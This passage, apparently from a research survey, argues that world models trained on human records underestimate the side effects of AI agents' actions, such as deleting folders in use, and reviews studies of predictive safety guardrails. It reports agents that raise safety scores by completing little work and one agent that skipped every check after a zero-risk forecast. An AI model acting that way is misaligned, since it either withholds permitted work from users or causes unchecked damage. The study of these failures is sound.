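If a folder's size is unrelated to whether it is in use, an agent that chose the folder for its size, without checking what it was for, has a 30% risk of deleting one that is in use. The 3.4% estimate is correct for people, who are twelve times as likely to delete an unused folder as one in use. The predictor applied that estimate to the agent as if the agent knew what those people know, as in the example of the prize and the frog.

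The agent could check first. Suppose it searches for programs that use the folder, and that the search finds them for 90% of the folders in use and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the risk falls to

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.10}{0.30 \times 0.10 + 0.70} \approx 4.1\%.$$

This is close to the predictor's original answer, but the agent now has evidence for it. A predictor that still assumes a person's judgment and counts the search as further evidence gives a figure about ten times too low.

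| What the agent has done | Actual risk | Forecast if the predictor assumes a person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 3.4% |
| Searched and found no program that uses the folder | 4.1% | 0.4% |

The agent could also write, "A script picked this folder by size, and nobody has checked whether it is in use." A predictor that treats this as certainly true should return to 30%. One that still gives equal probability to an informed person having made the choice would predict about 17%. When Gui and Toubia told a model that a price had been drawn at random, its error shrank but didn't disappear, so such a sentence may not remove the whole bias.

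More records of human deletions wouldn't reveal the problem. The error can also spread between linked modules. According to *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026), a wrong forecast of how an intervention affects one module can distort the forecasts for the modules that depend on it.

Some actions may have hardly any records. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains how a world model that learned from a single policy can stop responding to the action it is given. If the recorded actor nearly always does the same thing in a certain state, the model can fit the data by predicting what usually happens next, regardless of the action in the query. When asked about deleting a payroll folder, such a model might instead describe what happens when somebody archives it. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) therefore treats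 such forecasts as forecasts of interventions only if there are enough recorded cases of the action.

The bias can also make the predictor overestimate risk. An agent that deletes only temporary folders it created a minute ago has almost no risk of deleting the wrong one, however often people have made that mistake.

### Damage that local tests miss

Deleting a folder may break something immediately, but many side effects appear later and elsewhere. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose change to a database's structure causes harm one or two steps later.

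Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, tried to predict such damage. A coding agent typically works in one repository, the collection of files for a single program, and runs only that repository's tests. A change can pass all of them and still break another program that relied on the old behaviour. Su and colleagues call the set of components that a change breaks its blast set,

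$$B(s,a) = \{v : x_{\text{after}}(v) \neq x_{\text{before}}(v)\},$$

where $x(v)$ records whether component $v$ works.

The traditional method follows the known connections between programs and marks every component that a change could reach. It doesn't show which of those components will keep working after the change, and it misses connections that nobody recorded. Su and colleagues instead trained a language model on real outcomes. They restored a system to the same state several times and tried a different change each time, so that any difference in damage came from the change. Ordinary logs don't allow this comparison because they contain only one change from each state, and someone chose that change for a reason.

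The trained model's forecasts scored 0.571 on artificial systems it hadn't seen, against 0.431 for the traditional method. The score combines the share of broken components that a forecast identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct. The traditional method was still more accurate than the trained model when the connections were on record, but less accurate when they were unrecorded.

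The training also helped a small coding agent with 3 billion parameters. On real software libraries, it identified 50% of the affected components, up from 28%, and left an average of 0.31 components broken per task, down from 0.39. Changes picked at random were about as useful for training as targeted ones, at least with the full training set. This fits the folder example, since a predictor needs training examples of what happens when nobody has selected the action for being safe. But Su and colleagues didn't compare their method with ordinary further training, and in one of their side studies, quick tests of every component worked better than the forecasts.

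The gap between 3.4% and 30% matters because it can change whether the agent takes a precaution. Under their rule, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of damage exceeds the loss from the precaution divided by the loss from the damage. In their main experiment, the loss was 0.05 points for a precaution and 0.25 for a broken component, so the threshold was 20%. If the same ratio applied to backing up the folder, an agent would make a backup with the 30% forecast but not with the 3.4% forecast.

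### How an agent's actions differ from a person's

People don't write down many of the checks they make. Someone about to delete a shared folder may remember a colleague mentioning it, or notice that its files changed yesterday, and then write only "I deleted the old folder". An agent has to replace these checks with explicit ones. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method in which a model predicts what a proposed change will accomplish, lists ways the prediction could fail, and only then gathers evidence. The order matters because a model that raises and tests concerns together tends to raise only those that seem easy to settle. In the folder example, the model would have to write "a monthly job may read these files" before looking for such a job. Even a careful list won't supply information that only a colleague has.

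An agent's speed removes another safeguard. A person who clears out a server by hand may get a complaint after the second folder and stop, but an agent can delete hundreds of folders before the first monthly job fails. A forecast based on human experience may rest on the assumption that somebody will notice the problem in time.

Small forecasting errors add up when an agent repeats an action. If an agent deletes 20 unchecked folders, forecasting a 3.4% chance of failure for each implies 0.7 failures on average, but the agent should expect six, or 30%. Some actions, such as requesting a page from a small website, do harm only when repeated many times. Most descriptions of loading a web page concern a person who does it a few times, so a text predictor may miss this harm.

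Several copies of an agent may also provide less protection than several people. Suppose two people check a folder independently, and each overlooks 10% of the folders in use. If both find nothing, the risk that the folder is in use is about 0.4%. Two copies of one model that run the same search will miss the same folders, so the second search leaves the risk at 4.1%. A predictor given the text "two agents have checked" may treat the two checks as independent.

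Permissions can make an agent either more or less dangerous than the person the predictor imagines. An employee who lacks the right to delete a folder has to ask its owner, who may object. An agent running under an administrator's account can delete the folder without asking, while an agent confined to its own folder can't delete it at all. Kovalenko and Redchych describe tools that give each action only the access it needs, or that block actions that are hard to reverse. They also mention an older approach, which penalises an agent for making states of its environment unreachable. The predictor needs to know about any such restriction, since it changes what the action can do.

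People may react differently to an agent than to a person. Suppose the agent announces that it will delete the folder on Friday unless somebody objects. If colleagues ignore automated messages, their silence is weaker evidence that nobody needs the folder than it would be if a person had sent the message. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that predictions from a human expert influenced people's decisions more than predictions from an AI did. Those predictions were about the participants' own behaviour, so the result only suggests that the source of a message can matter.

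These differences follow from how agents work, but nobody seems to have measured how much each of them distorts a predictor's forecast.

### Plans that depend on other people's moves

A forecast can also be too optimistic when the predictor has exact information about who is acting but has to infer what everyone else will do. If it wrongly represents the agent as a person, it will predict the reactions a person would get.

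*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the next board in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters predicted the whole board correctly in 65.1% of cases when it saw every player's orders, and in 20.8% when it saw only one player's. With sixteen times as many training examples, a smaller model improved from 59.7% to 88.4% when it saw every player's orders, but only from 20.1% to 25.4% when it saw one player's.

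The researchers then tested whole plans from 500 starting positions. A plan succeeded if, after ten phases of the game, the player held at least as many supply centres (territories that support armies) as at the start. When GPT-6-Sol simulated the game and had to predict the opponents' orders, 83.6% of the plans succeeded in the simulation, but only 39.8% succeeded when the researchers replayed the same orders in the real game. When the researchers gave the model the opponents' orders, the simulation no longer overestimated success, with 41.0% of plans succeeding in the simulation and 41.4% in the real game.

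An agent that chose its orders during the real game succeeded 65.0% of the time. The replayed plans did worse even when the model had known the opponents' orders, probably because the plans' orders suited a simulated board that no longer matched the real one. Not knowing the opponents' moves therefore explains why the forecasts were too high, but not why the plans were poor. The opponents in these tests were copies of a program trained to imitate human players, and real people might respond differently to an AI player.

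Similarly, an agent working in an office may plan to move a shared folder and assume that everyone will update their links, because the plan works only if they do.

### Forecasts that agents ignore or misuse

A correct forecast prevents damage only if the agent uses it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that process both images and text try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. The tasks included pushing boxes and moving a robot arm. Since the copy behaved like the original, poor forecasts couldn't explain any failure.

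The option still lowered the average success rate of six models and left one unchanged. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by one or two percentage points. GPT-5 used the simulation in 21% of the tasks, and Llama 4 Maverick in nearly all of them. GPT-5 never used simulation on a separate set of questions about images, where a video model produced the simulations. Average performance fell on every type of agent task when the models had to simulate each action first.

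Some models kept replanning without making progress. Others used the simulator to confirm a single guess when they could have compared several. Runs with more simulations succeeded less often, though this may be because models simulate more on difficult tasks. These models are now old, and the better results for the GPT-5 pair suggest that newer models may use simulations better.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested newer models on office-style computer tasks and simulated household chores. In one setup, an agent could ask for a forecast of the risks and was free to ignore it. In another, a forecast of harm blocked the action until the agent revised it. On the computer tasks, optional forecasts raised the safety scores of two models and lowered those of the other two. Blocking raised all four scores, by 2.7 to 10.1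 points out of 100, but three of the models completed less of their work. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens. In the household tasks, it increased the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe for only one of the four models.

The safety gains didn't always come from what the forecasts contained. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations given to one model with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by a further 3.5 points, while its task score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the forecasts, so that safe actions looked harmful and vice versa, the safety score reached 90.1 and the task score dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets little done also breaks few rules, so a high safety score is weak evidence that its predictor understands side effects.

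Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. A predictor that always answered "nothing will break" would be correct for 96.6% of the folders people delete. In recorded runs, Zhao and colleagues found predictors that were fairly accurate overall but missed many of the risky cases. Several missed more when they had to predict further ahead.

In one run, an agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without checking anything. This suggests that a wrong forecast can be worse than none, because an agent that would otherwise have searched for programs that use the folder might skip the search after reading that the risk is 3.4%.

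### Describing the setting and learning from outcomes

A predictor can be wrong about the machine as well as the agent's tools. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a predictor assumed the wrong machine settings, so a harmful command looked safe.

*MLE-World* gives its model both the program and a description of the setting, which includes the installed software packages and their versions, an overview of the data and the time limit. After training on about 497,000 real runs, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly predicted the terminal output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, while the best of the much larger models that were only prompted reached 41.1%. The new programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training data. On three unfamiliar tasks, the gap was smaller, with scores of 53.3% and 42.1%. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit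 of describing the setting from that of training on real runs.

The model predicted every syntax error, because those are visible in the code. It was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time, which required estimating the running time from the size of the data and of the program's own model.

The system also uses the model's confidence to decide whether to rely on a forecast. If confidence is low, it normally runs the program instead. This selective approach saved 30 to 40% of the running time compared with executing every selected program. Running a self-contained program takes time but does little other harm. Deleting a folder to find out whether anything breaks could cause the damage the forecast was meant to prevent, so low confidence about an irreversible action should lead to a further check or a trial on a copy.

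Other systems correct the predictor while the agent works. The system in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this without changing the models' parameters. It stores the result of each action and shows the predictor the results of similar past actions. When a forecast is wrong, a language model writes a rule that might prevent the same mistake. The system also withholds low-confidence forecasts from the agent.

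In a text game about household tasks, these methods raised one Gemma model's share of exactly correct forecasts from 3.6% to 52.9%. In a game about science experiments, the share rose from 0.4% to 51.6%. An exact match requires the same wording, so part of the gain probably comes from learning how the games phrase their messages. The agents benefited much less. With one standard agent design, Gemma's success rate rose from 23.9% to 26.1% in the household game and from 44.4% to 52.2% in the science game. GPT-5.4-mini did better with forecasts in two of four settings and worse in the other two.

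Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong forecast lowers the success rate only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct. When they cleared the predictor's memory before each run, exact matches in the science game fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. In a separate planning test, clearing it before each task lowered success by only about one point. More accurate forecasts should therefore matter more for actions that an agent can't undo, which these games may not represent well.

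Learning from outcomes also depends on which outcomes the agent sees. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a predictor that improves by reading the real results of a few proposals it had rated highly. This can correct forecasts that were too favourable. Side effects are harder to learn from because they often appear in places the agent doesn't check. If the payroll program fails a month after the deletion and nobody tells the agent, its log will record a success. A predictor that learns from the log will then become more confident that such deletions are safe.

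### What people expect an AI to choose

Telling the predictor that the actor is an AI may not solve the problem, because people wrote much of the text about AI and may expect an AI to choose as a person would.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested this expectation in a laboratory experiment. Participants made choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, with real money at stake. They then predicted what GPT-4o had chosen on behalf of a human user in the same situations, and earned a bonus if they came close. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants' predictions also resembled their own choices. There was no evidence that participants with more experience of AI predicted its choices more accurately.

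According to the instructions, the AI was choosing for a human user, which may have made a humanlike choice seem more likely. None of the problems involved side effects. Still, if writers share this expectation, their stories and forecasts about AI agents may include human caution, such as asking a colleague before deleting a folder. A predictor could then represent the actor as an AI and still estimate a risk close to 3.4%. Enough logs of real agents in the training data would counteract this.

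People also judge the same act differently depending on who performs it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used scenarios in which either a human told an AI to hack bank accounts or an AI told a human to do it. With low agency, participants rated the human as the greater cause, more to blame and better able to foresee the harm, in either role. With medium agency, they gave the higher ratings to whichever of the two did the hacking. Written accounts of accidents may contain similar judgments and so mislead a predictor about what an AI agent causes.

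This is the closest existing work to a direct test, but it measured people's judgments of harm that had already happened in a story. No published experiment seems to vary only the actor in a query and compare the predicted side effects with what then happens. Researchers could run one fairly simply on copies of a server where they know which folders are in use. They could ask a predictor about the same deletions by "I", "a system administrator" and "an AI agent", each with and without a statement that nobody has checked whether the folders are in use, then delete the folders and count what breaks. If the predicted damage rose only when the query included that statement, and not when the actor changed, the predictor would be assuming by default that the actor had checked, whether human or AI.
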